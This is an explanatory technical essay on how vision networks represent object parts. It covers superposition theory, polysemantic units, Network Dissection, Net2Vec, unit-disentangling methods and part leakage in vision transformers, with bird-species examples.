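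A calculation for two features in one dimension shows how sparsity and importance interact. Let *p* = 1 − *S* be the probability that a feature is present. The main feature has importance 1, the extra one has importance *I*, and they occur independently. If the layer keeps only the main feature and guesses the average for the extra one, the expected loss is *I*(*p*/3 − *p*²/4). If it stores the two in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are present, and the expected loss is (1 + *I*)*p*²/6. Superposition is therefore better than ignoring the extra feature if

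*p* < 4*I* / (2 + 5*I*)

For two equally important features, the limit is 4/7, or about 57 per cent of inputs. If the extra feature is a tenth as important, it must be present in fewer than 16 per cent of inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained such networks over a wide range of sparsities and importances and found sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it the dimension to itself.

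These networks have no special axes, so one can't say which unit a feature belongs to. Elhage and colleagues therefore also put a ReLU on the compressed layer, with ten features and five units. Many units then each represented a single feature. As sparsity increased, more units became polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features, while a feature typically corresponded to a set of units. Superposition can therefore both split and merge features in the same layer. But the researchers found that this network doesn't use the ReLU on its compressed layer when it can work without it, which makes it a poor stand-in for real networks.

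Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem with a harder task. They trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features, which requires the ReLU. When the features were sparse, many units had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Almost all of such a unit's strongest activations come from its primary feature, so researchers who keep only the strongest activations, as Bau and colleagues did, can mistake a mixed unit for one that responds to a single feature.

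### What later theory adds

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, prove how much superposition can help in a nearly identical network. They replace the ReLU with an odd power, such as a cube, which also suppresses interference. Cubing reduces an unwanted reading of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a correct reading of 1 unchanged. They then compare the lowest error the network can achieve with the error from always answering zero.

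Without superposition, the reduction is of order *pm*, where *m* is the number of dimensions. With superposition and a cube, it is of order *pm*³ if there are more than *m*³ features and *p* is at most about 1/*m*³. With ten dimensions and features present once in a thousand inputs, the improvement is roughly a hundredfold, up to constants that the theorem doesn't specify. For less sparse features, the upper and lower bounds no longer match. If features are always present, superposition improves the reduction by at most a constant factor, at least for well-behaved distributions. The proof assumes that all features are equally important and mutually independent, so it supports the link between sparsity and superposition but doesn't cover the correlated parts of a bird.

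In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) prove that when a toy model has used up its capacity, its features settle into separate groups that each share a set of dimensions, and features in different groups don't interfere. In their illustration, "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" are opposite directions on a line perpendicular to it. The five features share three dimensions, with no interference between the two games.

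Ivanov and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why features share dimensions. Interference is incidental if the features share dimensions only because they rarely occur together, like marine biology and abstract algebra in a text, and structural if the shared space represents a real relationship, like the order of the days of the week. A beak and a crown appear on the same bird, so if they share dimensions in a bird classifier, the interference is probably not incidental.

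Superposition also affects whether splits and mergers will look the same in another network. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, consider two networks that represent the same *n* features in *m* units but mix them in unrelated ways. Common measures of similarity, which equal 1 for identical representations, then fall to about *m*/*n* when *m* is much smaller than *n*. With 512 units and a hypothetical 5,000 shared features, the measured similarity would be about 0.1. A map of "unit 37" from one training run would then have no counterpart in another.

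This prediction depends on different networks mixing features in unrelated ways. In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, correlations between features strongly influenced which of them ended up together, so some mergers should recur in networks trained on the same photographs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not cover networks with shared tendencies.

### Mixed units without a shortage of dimensions

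Lecomte and colleagues (2024), cited by Cui and colleagues, showed that polysemantic units can also arise incidentally from noise or from sparse regularisation, a penalty that encourages a layer to use few active units. A polysemantic unit therefore doesn't prove that a layer is short of dimensions. Noise can also explain why a network spreads one part over several units. If every unit adds independent noise of the same size, averaging four units that all carry the crown reduces the noise variance to a quarter.

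Limits on the size of weights can have a similar effect. Suppose unit 1 computes *c* + *b* and unit 2 computes *c* − *b*, in a layer without a ReLU. Adding the units gives 2*c* and subtracting them gives 2*b*, so weights of 1 and −1 produce signals of strength 2. Two dedicated units would need weights of √2 to match this. If no single weight may exceed 1, the mixed code gives a stronger signal. If the limit applies to the sum of squared weights, as in the usual form of weight decay, both codes have the same total, so the limit doesn't push training to undo the mixture.

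The starting values of the weights matter too. In a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a way of initialising and training toy models that gives every unit a single feature. They suggest that, at least in some limits, this doesn't reduce performance. In another comment, Kshitij Sachan reports that the boundaries between ignored, shared and dedicated features look quite different with other activation functions. The number of features and dimensions therefore isn't enough to predict how mixed the units will be.

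### Parts that occur together

The calculations so far assumed that features occur independently. Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models in which some features always appeared together and others never did.

When two pairs of correlated features shared two dimensions, the features in each pair ended up orthogonal. When the features in each pair never occurred together, they pointed in opposite directions. In a larger case, two groups of ten features shared ten dimensions. The features in each group always appeared together and were nearly orthogonal, and the overlaps were between the groups.

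If there isn't room for correlated features to be orthogonal, their directions lie side by side. Three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions formed a hexagon, with the two features of each pair next to each other, as long as the features were present in at most about 5 per cent of inputs. When the features were present more often, some pairs each collapsed into a single direction. One pair had collapsed at 5 to 15 per cent, two at 15 to 20 per cent, and all three at 25 to 50 per cent. A collapsed pair is a merger in the strictest sense, because the layer keeps only the sum of the two features and loses their difference.

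The case of two features in one dimension shows why correlation has this effect. The table gives the expected loss if both features are equally important and each is present in 10 per cent of inputs:

| What the layer does | Features occur independently | Features always occur together |
|---|---|---|
| keeps one and guesses the average of the other | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| stores them in opposite directions | 0.003 | 0.033 |
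| merges them into one direction | 0.031 | 0.008 |

Independent features are best represented in opposite directions, because they rarely interfere with each other. Features that always occur together would interfere every time, so giving them opposite directions is worse than ignoring one of them, and merging them is best. Merging still leaves some error because the toy model draws the two features' strengths independently. If the strengths were always equal, merging would lose nothing.

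A network can also merge uncorrelated features. In a comment published by Elhage and colleagues, Tom McGrath found the exact solution for a network without biases that represents two features in one dimension. If both features were important and often present, the best solution gave them almost equal weights. The missing biases explain at least part of this result. When both features are always present, merging them gives a loss of 1/12. Ignoring one gives a loss of 1/3 if the network must output zero for it, but only 1/12 if it can output the average. A network with biases therefore gains nothing by merging them.

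A network may also merge correlated features early in training and separate them later. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent two groups of three correlated features in three dimensions. It first learned a solution like that of principal component analysis, which captures what correlated features have in common, and then one with separate directions for the features. But they are much less confident that their results on geometry and training carry over to real networks than that superposition does.

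### Why species labels don't separate a beak from a crown

The toy model has to reconstruct every feature, so its loss rises if it confuses a beak with a crown. A bird classifier only has to name the species. If two parts always appear together, it can do this without telling them apart.

Suppose the score for a species is a weighted sum of the crown and the beak:

score = *w*₁*c* + *w*₂*b*

If both parts are present with the same strength *s* in every photograph of the species, and absent in all others, this becomes

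score = (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*s*

Only the sum of the weights affects the score. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) produce the same score for every photograph, so they fit the species labels equally well. In gradient descent, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so their difference stays at its random starting value.

Weight decay removes this difference between the two weights by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of their squares. The pairs (2, 0), (1, 1) and (5, −3) all add up to 2, but their squares sum to 4, 2 and 34. For any fixed sum, the penalty is lowest when the weights are equal. The crown and the beak then contribute equally, even if an ornithologist would find one more useful than the other.

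Parts with equal weights can still have separate units. Whether weight decay favours a shared unit also depends on the weights into the last layer. Suppose that layer can contain either a unit for each part or a single unit that responds to both, and the score must be 4 when both parts have strength 1. If each unit responds to only one part, the smallest possible penalty is 8. A single crown unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 has this penalty, and splitting the score evenly between a crown unit and a beak unit gives the same penalty. A merged unit needs incoming weights of about 1.19 from each part and an outgoing weight of about 1.68, which gives a penalty of about 5.7. Weight decay therefore favours the merged unit, because both parts use the same outgoing weight.

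One unit can join two parts even when they are in different positions. A standard ResNet-34 averages each unit's response over all positions before it computes the scores, so a unit that responds to the crown in one place and the beak in another passes on the two responses combined, as if they were in the same place.

Photographs in which the beak is hidden make little difference either. They break the perfect correlation, but the crown and the beak are still evidence for the same species, so a unit that responds to either one still supports the right answer, though more weakly.

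The labels do help separate two parts if another species has only one of them. The white-throated sparrow also has a black-striped crown, but not the orange-pink beak. Suppose the score for "white-crowned sparrow" should be 1 for a bird with the crown and the beak, and 0 for one with the crown and a white throat patch. The weights with the lowest penalty are 1/3 for the crown, 2/3 for the beak and −1/3 for the throat patch. The beak now counts twice as much as the crown, but the crown still contributes because the network can use the throat patch to rule out the other species.

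This makes the merger that Kondapaneni and colleagues reported less clear-cut than a merger of two parts found on only one species. Training favored treating the crown and the beak differently, but the throat patch and other marks may have made complete separation unnecessary.

### Do bird parts meet the sparsity condition?

Superposition might also explain this merger if parts count as occurring together only when they share a position in the image. The crown and the beak are almost always in the same photograph, but they occupy different places in it. Elhage and colleagues define sparsity by position, noting that most positions in an image contain no horizontal edge, curve or dog's head. They didn't test this on birds, so the following explanation is inferred from the structure of the network.

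The sparsity requirement alone is easy to meet. If a mark belongs to only one of 200 equally photographed species, it appears in 0.5 per cent of photographs. If it also covers four of the 196 cells in the last layer's grid, it is present at about 0.01 per cent of positions. A generic "beak" feature is present in almost every photograph, but perhaps at only 1 per cent of positions. Both position figures are far below the 57 per cent at which two equally important, independent features can share a dimension.

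Co-occurrence is a stricter test, and its result depends on the layer. In the middle of the network, each position has its own activation vector. If the crown and the beak are in different positions, they rarely add to the same vector, so they behave like features that never occur together. The toy model predicts that such features can share a dimension, and even point in opposite directions. The next layer could separate them with one ReLU unit for positive values and another for negative values.

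At the end of the network, averaging over all positions combines the crown and the beak into one vector. If they pointed in opposite directions, they would cancel, and neither would contribute to the species score. No ReLU comes between the average and the score to filter out interference at individual positions. At this last step, two parts can therefore point in opposite directions only if they rarely appear in the same image, and the parts of one bird usually appear together.

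Neighbouring parts may occur together at the same position even in the middle layers. The base of the beak and the front of the crown can fall into the same cell of the last grid, and features at the crown's position may also describe the nearby beak. Superposition should therefore join distant parts, such as a crown and an undertail, more readily than adjacent ones. The reported merger joins two adjacent parts, which is slight evidence against superposition as its cause.

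Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals, gives a rough estimate of how much co-occurrence a layer can tolerate. Liu and colleagues cite the rule that about *k* ln(*n*/*k*) units are enough to recover *n* features when at most *k* are present at once. With 512 units and 5,000 features, this allows about 140 simultaneous features, up to a constant factor. The few parts of one bird are well within this limit. But the rule applies to elaborate recovery procedures, and a single weighted sum followed by a ReLU can recover fewer features. A layer may therefore contain separable features for the crown and the beak even though the network's next step mixes them.

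### Which mechanism predicts splits, and which predicts mergers?

A distributed code is the most direct explanation for a part spread over several units. It requires neither a shortage of dimensions nor any particular correlation between parts. But it doesn't cut the part into pieces. In the example with (0.8, 0.6), both units respond wherever there is crown, so each map covers the whole crown or none of it. A score based on the best map falls only if every unit also responds to something else in the photograph.

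The two wing stripes of the Bohemian waxwing are a different case, because each map covered only one stripe. The network could cause this split only if it had features that respond differently to the two stripes, for example because the stripes differ in width or in the colour next to them. The species labels don't explain the split, since both stripes indicate the same bird, and weight decay would favour joining them. The split may instead come from features built on general properties such as edges and colours, which don't correspond to named bird parts, or from the factorisation that produced the maps.

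Correlation best explains why a network merges parts of the same bird. If correlation is the cause, the merged parts should usually appear together and be evidence for the same species, and they should be easier to separate if other species have only one of them. Such a merger also lowers the overlap score, because both parts are visible in the photograph.

Superposition best predicts mergers in which one unit responds to things that appear in different photographs, such as the crown of one species and the foot of another. These mergers can be common without affecting the overlap score. If a photograph contains only the crown, the unit's map for it covers only the crown, so the score doesn't reflect the unit's response to the foot in other photographs.

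## How often does a single unit match a single part?

Units that match a single part are rare. In AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012 that many early studies used, human raters linked about 6 or 7 per cent of units to a recognisable part of an object. A weighted combination of units usually outlines a named object or part better than the best single unit.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues made the first large measurement, using a method they called Network Dissection. They combined several labelled image datasets into one called Broden, which has 1,197 concepts, including 234 parts. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". They called a unit a detector for a concept if the top 0.5 per cent of its activations had a pooled intersection over union (IoU) above 0.04 with that concept.

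*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, objects that this threshold is surprisingly low and lacks a justification, and that even the best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. But the fixed share of activations limits the possible scores. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the image area and a concept covers 5 per cent, the IoU can't exceed 0.5/5, or 0.1, even if the unit is active only inside the concept. The limit is also 0.1 for a small part that covers 0.05 per cent. In either case, a unit whose activations were unrelated to the concept would score below 0.005, so 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level. A score of 0.04 therefore shows a real association, but not that the unit outlines the concept.

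*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a unit can detect an object well but outline it poorly. The study examined VGG-16, a deeper convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and kitchens. One unit had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, but a threshold on its strongest activation distinguished photographs of airplanes from other photographs with 85.6 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

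For AlexNet, Bau and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw the 15 image patches that activated a unit most strongly and decided whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, 194 of 256 units had a human-written description that raters accepted. Raters accepted Network Dissection's labels for 71 per cent of these 194 units, or about 54 per cent of the whole layer. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the study by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), classifies 114 of the 194 units as object units and only 16 as part units.

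These figures probably overstate how cleanly units match concepts, because the raters saw only the strongest activations. Broden's vocabulary has the opposite effect, because a unit that detects something it doesn't include gets a low score.

Units match named concepts much better than random directions do, so chance doesn't explain the matches. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which preserves all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. However, the network can perform well without this alignment. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on rotated activations, the network classified 51.7 per cent of scenes correctly, compared with 51.9 per cent without the rotation.

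Many more concepts also had a matching unit when Zhou and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, while accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point. Going to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few further concepts. Some mixing in the narrow layer may therefore come from having too few units, but that can't explain why most concepts still had no matching unit in the wide layer.

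A network doesn't necessarily rely on the units that match a concept. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* reports that up to 37 units match "airplane" in one large ResNet, and predicts that removing all of them would do little harm. Bau and colleagues found larger effects in their 2020 study when they chose units by importance. For each of 365 types of scene, they removed the 20 units whose individual removal most reduced accuracy at telling that scene from the others. Accuracy fell to 53 per cent on average, close to guessing. Removing the other 492 units reduced accuracy by only 3.6 per cent. Accuracy for a scene therefore depends mostly on a small group of units, but the experiment doesn't test whether the units that match "airplane" are the ones that carry information about airplanes.

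### Parts and whole objects

In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, Bau and colleagues found units that matched 51 kinds of object but only 22 kinds of part. The number of parts peaked at 25 two layers earlier. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), in which people named what units respond to, also found that, in a network trained on objects, part units were most common before the last convolutional layer. An analysis of only the last layer may therefore miss some units that match parts.

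The training task also affects how often units match parts. Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of kitchens. In the layer with the most matches, they found 41 units that matched parts and 19 that matched whole objects. A generator has to draw the parts of a stove, not just recognise the kitchen as a classifier does.

In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016) treated every unit of an AlexNet as a detector for each of 105 parts, such as horse ears and bicycle wheels, from 16 kinds of object. Each peak in a unit's activation map counted as a detection. The image region that feeds a peak is square and often much larger than the part, so they trained a correction that moved and resized the region to fit the part's bounding box. A detection was correct if its IoU with the true box was at least 0.4.

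They measured average precision (AP), which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a detector finds most instances of the part with few false alarms. They also searched for the group of units whose combined detections gave the highest AP. These are some of the results for the last convolutional layer:

| Part | AP of the best unit | AP of the best group found | Units in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
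| horse torso | 65.2 | 72.3 | 29 |
| person's head | 58.2 | 58.2 | 1 |
| cat's head | 53.9 | 59.1 | 10 |
| cow's head | 24.6 | 41.7 | 34 |
| horse ear | 6.1 | 6.6 | 4 |
| person's foot | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6 |
| mean of 105 parts | 19.0 | 24.2 | 18.8 |

Only the person's head comes close to matching a single unit. Even with groups of units, only 34 of the 105 parts reached an AP of 30. The test was generous because the researchers used photographs from the network's own training set and searched only inside the box around the right object. Without box correction, the mean for the best unit was 6.1 instead of 19.0.

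Large parts did much better than small ones, with a correlation of 0.7 between size and AP. Wheels and people's heads were exceptions, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute to how useful these parts are for recognising the object. The diagnostic marks of birds could also do well for this reason, since they are small but useful for telling species apart, though the study didn't include a network trained on bird species.

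The groups improve the AP because different units respond to different appearances of a part, such as a cow's head seen from the front or from the side. This kind of split, across photographs, wouldn't lower the score in the bird study, which picks the best map for each photograph separately. A split within one photograph, such as the waxwing's two wing stripes, requires units that each cover only a piece of the part.

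Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found such units when they showed raters the images that activated each unit most strongly. On average across kinds of object, about 7 per cent of units responded consistently to a part. Another 10 per cent responded consistently to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part (a split) or several parts together (a merger). Most units didn't respond consistently to anything the raters could name.

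### One unit or a weighted combination

The rotation test compared units with random directions. In Net2Vec, Fong and Vedaldi instead looked for the best direction for each concept. They used an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and tested the 682 Broden concepts that have masks.

For the single-unit test, they picked the unit with the highest IoU on training images and scored it on others. For the combination, they gave each unit *k* a weight *w*ₖ and marked a pixel as part of the concept if the weights of all units active there added up to more than zero:

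Σ *w*ₖ × [unit *k* is above its threshold] > 0

A weighted combination of units can separate parts that one unit merges, because weights can be negative. Joining the units' maps can't do this. Suppose one unit has an activation of 1 on both the crown and the beak, and another has an activation of 1 on the beak only. With weights of 1 and −2, the sum is 1 on the crown and −1 on the beak, so the combination marks only the crown.

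The table gives the percentage of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best unit. The second row is for a simpler task, deciding whether an image contains the concept.

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outlining the concept | 91.6 | 86.8 | 84.0 | 82.3 | 75.7 |
| recognising it in an image | 87.8 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 87.9 | 88.1 |

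These percentages include ties, so they don't give the share of concepts that need several units. In Fong and Vedaldi's networks trained with labels, combinations scored on average about two to four times as high as single units. In networks trained without labels, for example by tracking objects in videos, they scored five to six times as high.

The remaining concepts don't show that one unit is better than any combination. A single unit is a combination in which all other weights are zero, so a perfectly fitted combination could never do worse than the single unit on the images used to fit it. Fong and Vedaldi traced the failures to two causes. Some concepts had few examples, mostly between 10 and 100, so the weights fitted chance details of those images. Others covered less than 1 per cent of the image on average, which made training unstable, especially in later layers, which have coarse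 grids. In the recognition task, 103 of the 133 failures in the last layer had at most 20 positive examples. Both problems are likely to affect small bird markings.

Small size also complicates the question of how many units a part needs. When Fong and Vedaldi limited the number of units, they outlined parts best with 8 units, objects with 16, and colours with 128. Using more than 8 units made the results for parts worse, and they suspect this was because the extra weights made training less stable. If so, 8 may be the number of units they could fit reliably rather than the number a part needs.

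For "dog" and "train", the best single unit also had an IoU of zero in many individual photographs, which the IoU pooled over all images did not show. Often this was because none of the unit's activations reached the threshold. The combination of units usually produced informative outlines, even in photographs near the bottom of its non-zero scores.

Many units were the best match for several concepts. In the first layer, about 15 per cent of units were the best match for at least 20 concepts in the outlining task. Some sharing is unavoidable, since 682 concepts divided among the 256 units of the last layer average 2.7 per unit. The best of 256 units may also still match a concept poorly. Unit 66 in the last layer is a more informative example, because it responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows and outlines all three well in the best photographs.

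The scoring rule encourages this kind of sharing. Fong and Vedaldi computed the IoU for "sheep" only on images that contain sheep, so responding to cows in other images does not lower a unit's score. The combinations were learned from the same images, so training did little to stop them from responding to other animals. This may be why the weights for "dog" and "cat" were so similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. Network Dissection also counts images without the concept, so responding to cows would lower a unit's score for "sheep".

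### Separating a unit by its images

If a unit responds to several things, one can try to sort the images that activate it, as O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) do in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*. They took the 100 images that most strongly activate a unit in a late layer of Inception V3, another convolutional network. For each image, they averaged the activation of each of the layer's 2,048 units over the picture, which gives a vector with one number per unit. They grouped nearby vectors, removed outliers and groups of fewer than five images, and averaged the vectors in each remaining group. This average, scaled to length 1, is the group's concept vector.

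Unit 35 responded to apples, to sports scenes and, in three images, to net-like patterns. The method discarded the nets and returned one direction for apples and one for sports. Unit 16 responded to many kinds of elliptical objects, which the method put in a single group. For Unit 1, which responded to underwater scenes, the method separated scuba divers from other scenes under a strict setting for how far apart two groups must be. It combined them under a looser setting, so the number of concepts found in a unit depends partly on the researcher's choice.

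O'Mahony and colleagues report that most of the units they examined in this layer were mixed to some degree. To test the new directions, they asked eight people, three of them experts, to pick the odd one out among images from different directions. The participants answered correctly every time and agreed with the proposed labels 97 per cent of the time. The test covered directions from only eight units and didn't include the original units for comparison.

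They also found that the images of a group lie much closer to its concept vector than to the unit's axis. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the vector is the average of those same images. The vector also includes everything else the images have in common. If most of the sports photographs show grass, the "sports" direction will include grass even if unit 35 does not respond to it.

### Separating a unit by its inputs

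Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) try to avoid this problem in *PURE*. They also start with the 100 images that activate a unit most strongly, but group them by why the unit was active. For each unit *i* in the layer below, they calculate its contribution to the activation of unit *k*:

*R*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ × ∂*A*ₖ/∂*A*ᵢ

Here *A* is an activation, and the second factor is how much unit *k* changes per small change in unit *i*. For a weighted sum, the product is the activation multiplied by the weight.

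Suppose that unit *k* adds up signals for fur and for parallel lines, each with weight 1, and ignores grass:

| Photograph | Activations (fur, lines, grass) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| dog on a lawn | (4, 0, 8) | (4, 0, 0) |
| dog indoors | (4, 0, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| maze on a lawn | (0, 4, 8) | (0, 4, 0) |

The dog on the lawn is closer to the maze (a distance of 5.7) than to the other dog (8) when the images are compared by their activations, but the two dogs are identical and the maze is separate when they are compared by their contributions. Dreyer and colleagues call each group of contributions a "virtual" unit and assign a new image to the nearest group.

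The researchers applied the method to the second-to-last layer of three ResNets. In ResNet-50, one unit responded to printed letters and orcas, another to lipstick and boars, and a third to badgers and to hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. The method separated each pair. They estimate that a few hundred of the 2,048 units are strongly mixed, based on how similar the images within each group were after sorting. Most units gained little from sorting.

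To compare methods, Dreyer and colleagues cropped each image to the region that activated the unit and used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to measure how similar the crops were. A good method should put similar crops in the same group and dissimilar crops in different groups. PURE did this better than grouping by activations in all three ResNets and with two to five groups. With two groups in ResNet-101, it did almost as well as grouping the crops by appearance with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels.

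Neither method would separate the crown and beak of the white-crowned sparrow, because both put each photograph into exactly one group. If a unit responds to crowns and beaks, nearly every photograph of the species activates it through both, so the photographs all end up in the same group. Separating the two parts would require sorting the contributions within each photograph.

### Letters and orcas, or several farm animals

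The letters-and-orcas unit and the animal-torso unit both respond to several named things, but only the first is clearly polysemantic. Letters and orcas share no obvious property that would explain why one unit responds to both. The torsos of sheep, horses and cows look alike, and "torso of a grazing animal" describes all three. Fong and Vedaldi likewise suggest that a unit's concepts often share a property, which may or may not have a name.

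The overlap score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Suppose a unit outlines the torsos of all three animals perfectly, and the torsos of each kind cover the same total area in a collection of images. The unit's pooled IoU with "sheep torso" is 1/3, but broadening the label to "torso of a grazing animal" raises it to 1. Combining the masks for letters and orcas could also raise the score, but the combined label wouldn't describe a property that people recognise.

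A network may treat two things as one feature even if people consider them unrelated. Dreyer and colleagues found a unit that responds to toy windmills and dog ears. CLIP put the two in separate groups, as most people probably would, but the contributions from the layer below didn't separate them. The unit seems to respond to triangular shapes. This suggests a test that doesn't depend on names. A unit probably detects one general property if the same lower units activate it for both things, and probably combines two properties if different lower units do. The test isn't decisive because it examines only the layer below, where two different signals may already have merged.

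### Units in a vision transformer

Network Dissection and Net2Vec mainly tested AlexNet and other convolutional networks from before 2017. The later studies of Inception V3 and ResNets confirm that polysemantic units exist, but they don't recount how many units match parts. Many current image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and let every patch exchange information with all others, so the older percentages may not apply to them.

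In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (2025) examined units in the vision transformer of a large version of CLIP. They made 500 simple images, each with one to five objects, using five shapes, six colours and five positions. For each of 24,576 units, they took the 30 images with the highest activation and counted how often each of the 16 properties occurred. If *a*ᵢ is the share of property *i* in this count, the unit's entropy is

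−Σ *a*ᵢ ln *a*ᵢ

Entropy is low when a few properties dominate, so the researchers looked for selective units among those with the lowest entropy. Unit 563, in the 16th of the network's 24 blocks, responded to circles and squares and to the colours pink and red. Its activation was high for images with these properties and low for an image with only a triangle. Another unit responded to circles, pentagons and the centre of the image.

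However, the entropy measure makes mixed units that require a combination of properties look more selective than units that detect a single property. Every object has a shape, a colour and a position. If each image contained one object, a unit that responds to circles of any colour in any position would have an entropy of 2.23, while a unit that responds only to red circles in the centre would have an entropy of 1.10. This bias can't explain the mixture of circles and squares, which raises the entropy, but it means that the lowest-entropy units don't show how common mixed units are.

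A distributed code would also produce the mixed units that Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues regard as proof of superposition. Such a code is especially likely here because the researchers recorded the output of a linear step with no unit-by-unit nonlinear function directly after it.

The researchers also tested whether shared units make properties harder to tell apart. Pairs of properties that shared more units tended to lie closer together in CLIP's final output, and a simple classifier confused them more often. The researchers call the correlation weak, and it doesn't show that the shared units cause the confusion.

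For attribution maps, the position of the activations matters more. Unit 563 was also active outside the circles and squares. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues offer two explanations. Information moves between patches as it passes through the layers, and earlier research found that vision transformers use background patches to store information about the whole image. A unit that responds only to circles could therefore be active on the background and have a low IoU with the circle's mask, even though it neither splits nor merges parts.

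## Do the features taken from one part also describe the others?

In the vision transformers tested so far, features taken from one part also describe the others. In *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2026) found that features taken from a bird's wing predict the attributes of its head almost as well as features taken from the head itself. They call this intra-object leakage, meaning that activations from one part's location carry information about the object's other parts.

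Leakage can make an overlap score understate or overstate how much the network used a part. Grad-CAM, for example, computes its map on the coarse grid of a late layer and then enlarges it to the size of the photograph. If the grid cells over the head also carry information about the wing, the map may highlight the head when the evidence came from the wing. The map then overlaps little with the wing mask even though the network used the wing, and overlaps heavily with the head mask even though the network may not have used the head.

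### Late and early masking

In every layer of a vision transformer, an operation called attention adds to each image patch's vector of activations a weighted mixture of the vectors of all patches. Suppose a head patch's vector ends up with 80 per cent of its own signal and 20 per cent of a wing patch's. It still mostly describes the head, but if the two signals lie along different directions, a linear probe can recover the wing's signal in full by multiplying it by 5. A network's patch vectors can therefore be local enough to outline objects well and still contain information about other parts.

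To measure leakage, Aniraj and colleagues divided each bird into regions with PDiscoFormer, their earlier method for finding recurring parts without part labels. They matched these regions to seven named parts, such as the head, wing and tail, using the key points that come with the CUB bird photographs. They then trained a linear probe on each region's features to predict 248 attributes of all seven parts, such as a hooked bill or a blue wing.

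They computed each region's features in two ways. Late masking runs the whole image through the network and then averages the vectors of the patches in the region. Early masking blocks attention between regions in every layer, so nothing from the wing can reach the head's features. With early masking, the probe reads a summary token, an extra vector that belongs to no patch. Each region has its own copy of this token, which collects information only from that region.

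The researchers scored the probes by mean average precision (mAP), the average precision averaged over attributes, here on a scale from 0 to 1. The part specificity of a named part *g* compares the regions that match it with the rest:

PS(*g*) = average mAP of the matching regions − average mAP of the other regions

Both averages cover only the attributes of part *g*. If head regions predict head attributes with an mAP of 0.40 and the other regions reach 0.38, the head's specificity is 0.02. The final score is the average specificity over all named parts.

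A low specificity doesn't prove leakage. A probe that has access only to a black wing can guess that the head is black too, because many birds have similar colours all over. Early masking removes the leakage but leaves these correlations in place, so Aniraj and colleagues compare the two conditions. They also tested photographs of celebrities' faces from a data set called CelebA, with attributes such as a big nose or a hat:

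| Network | Birds, late | Birds, early | Faces, late | Faces, early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.036 | 0.266 |
| DINOv2 | 0.032 | 0.062 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| DINOv1 | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 | 0.260 |
| CLIP | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.272 |
| MAE | 0.033 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| CLIPpy | 0.027 | 0.057 | 0.037 | 0.261 |
| DenseSSL | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.036 | 0.257 |
| SelfPatch | 0.047 | – | 0.056 | – |
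| SAM | 0.017 | – | 0.094 | – |

Early masking raised the specificity of every network that allowed the comparison. The researchers describe the increase as about threefold on birds and tenfold on faces, but it ranges from 1.2 to 3.7 times on birds and from 4 to 15 times on faces. The last four networks in the table still leak, although their training encourages local features. SAM, which learned from outlines of objects, has the highest late-masking score on faces and ties for the lowest on birds. Aniraj and colleagues suspect that its training data contained many faces.

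### Why bird parts are harder to separate than parts of a face

Even with early masking, DINOv3 reaches a specificity of only 0.070 on birds, compared with 0.266 on faces. Aniraj and colleagues attribute this difference to real-world correlations, since the colours of a bird's head and wing tend to go together, whereas wearing a hat is only weakly related to smiling.

Suppose a probe has to decide whether a bird's head is black, half of all heads are black, and the wing has the same colour as the head in 90 per cent of birds. For simplicity, the table uses the share of correct answers instead of mAP:

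| | Head features | Wing features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated colours, early masking | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Correlated colours, late masking with full leakage | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Independent colours, early masking | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Independent colours, late masking with full leakage | 1 | 1 | 0 |

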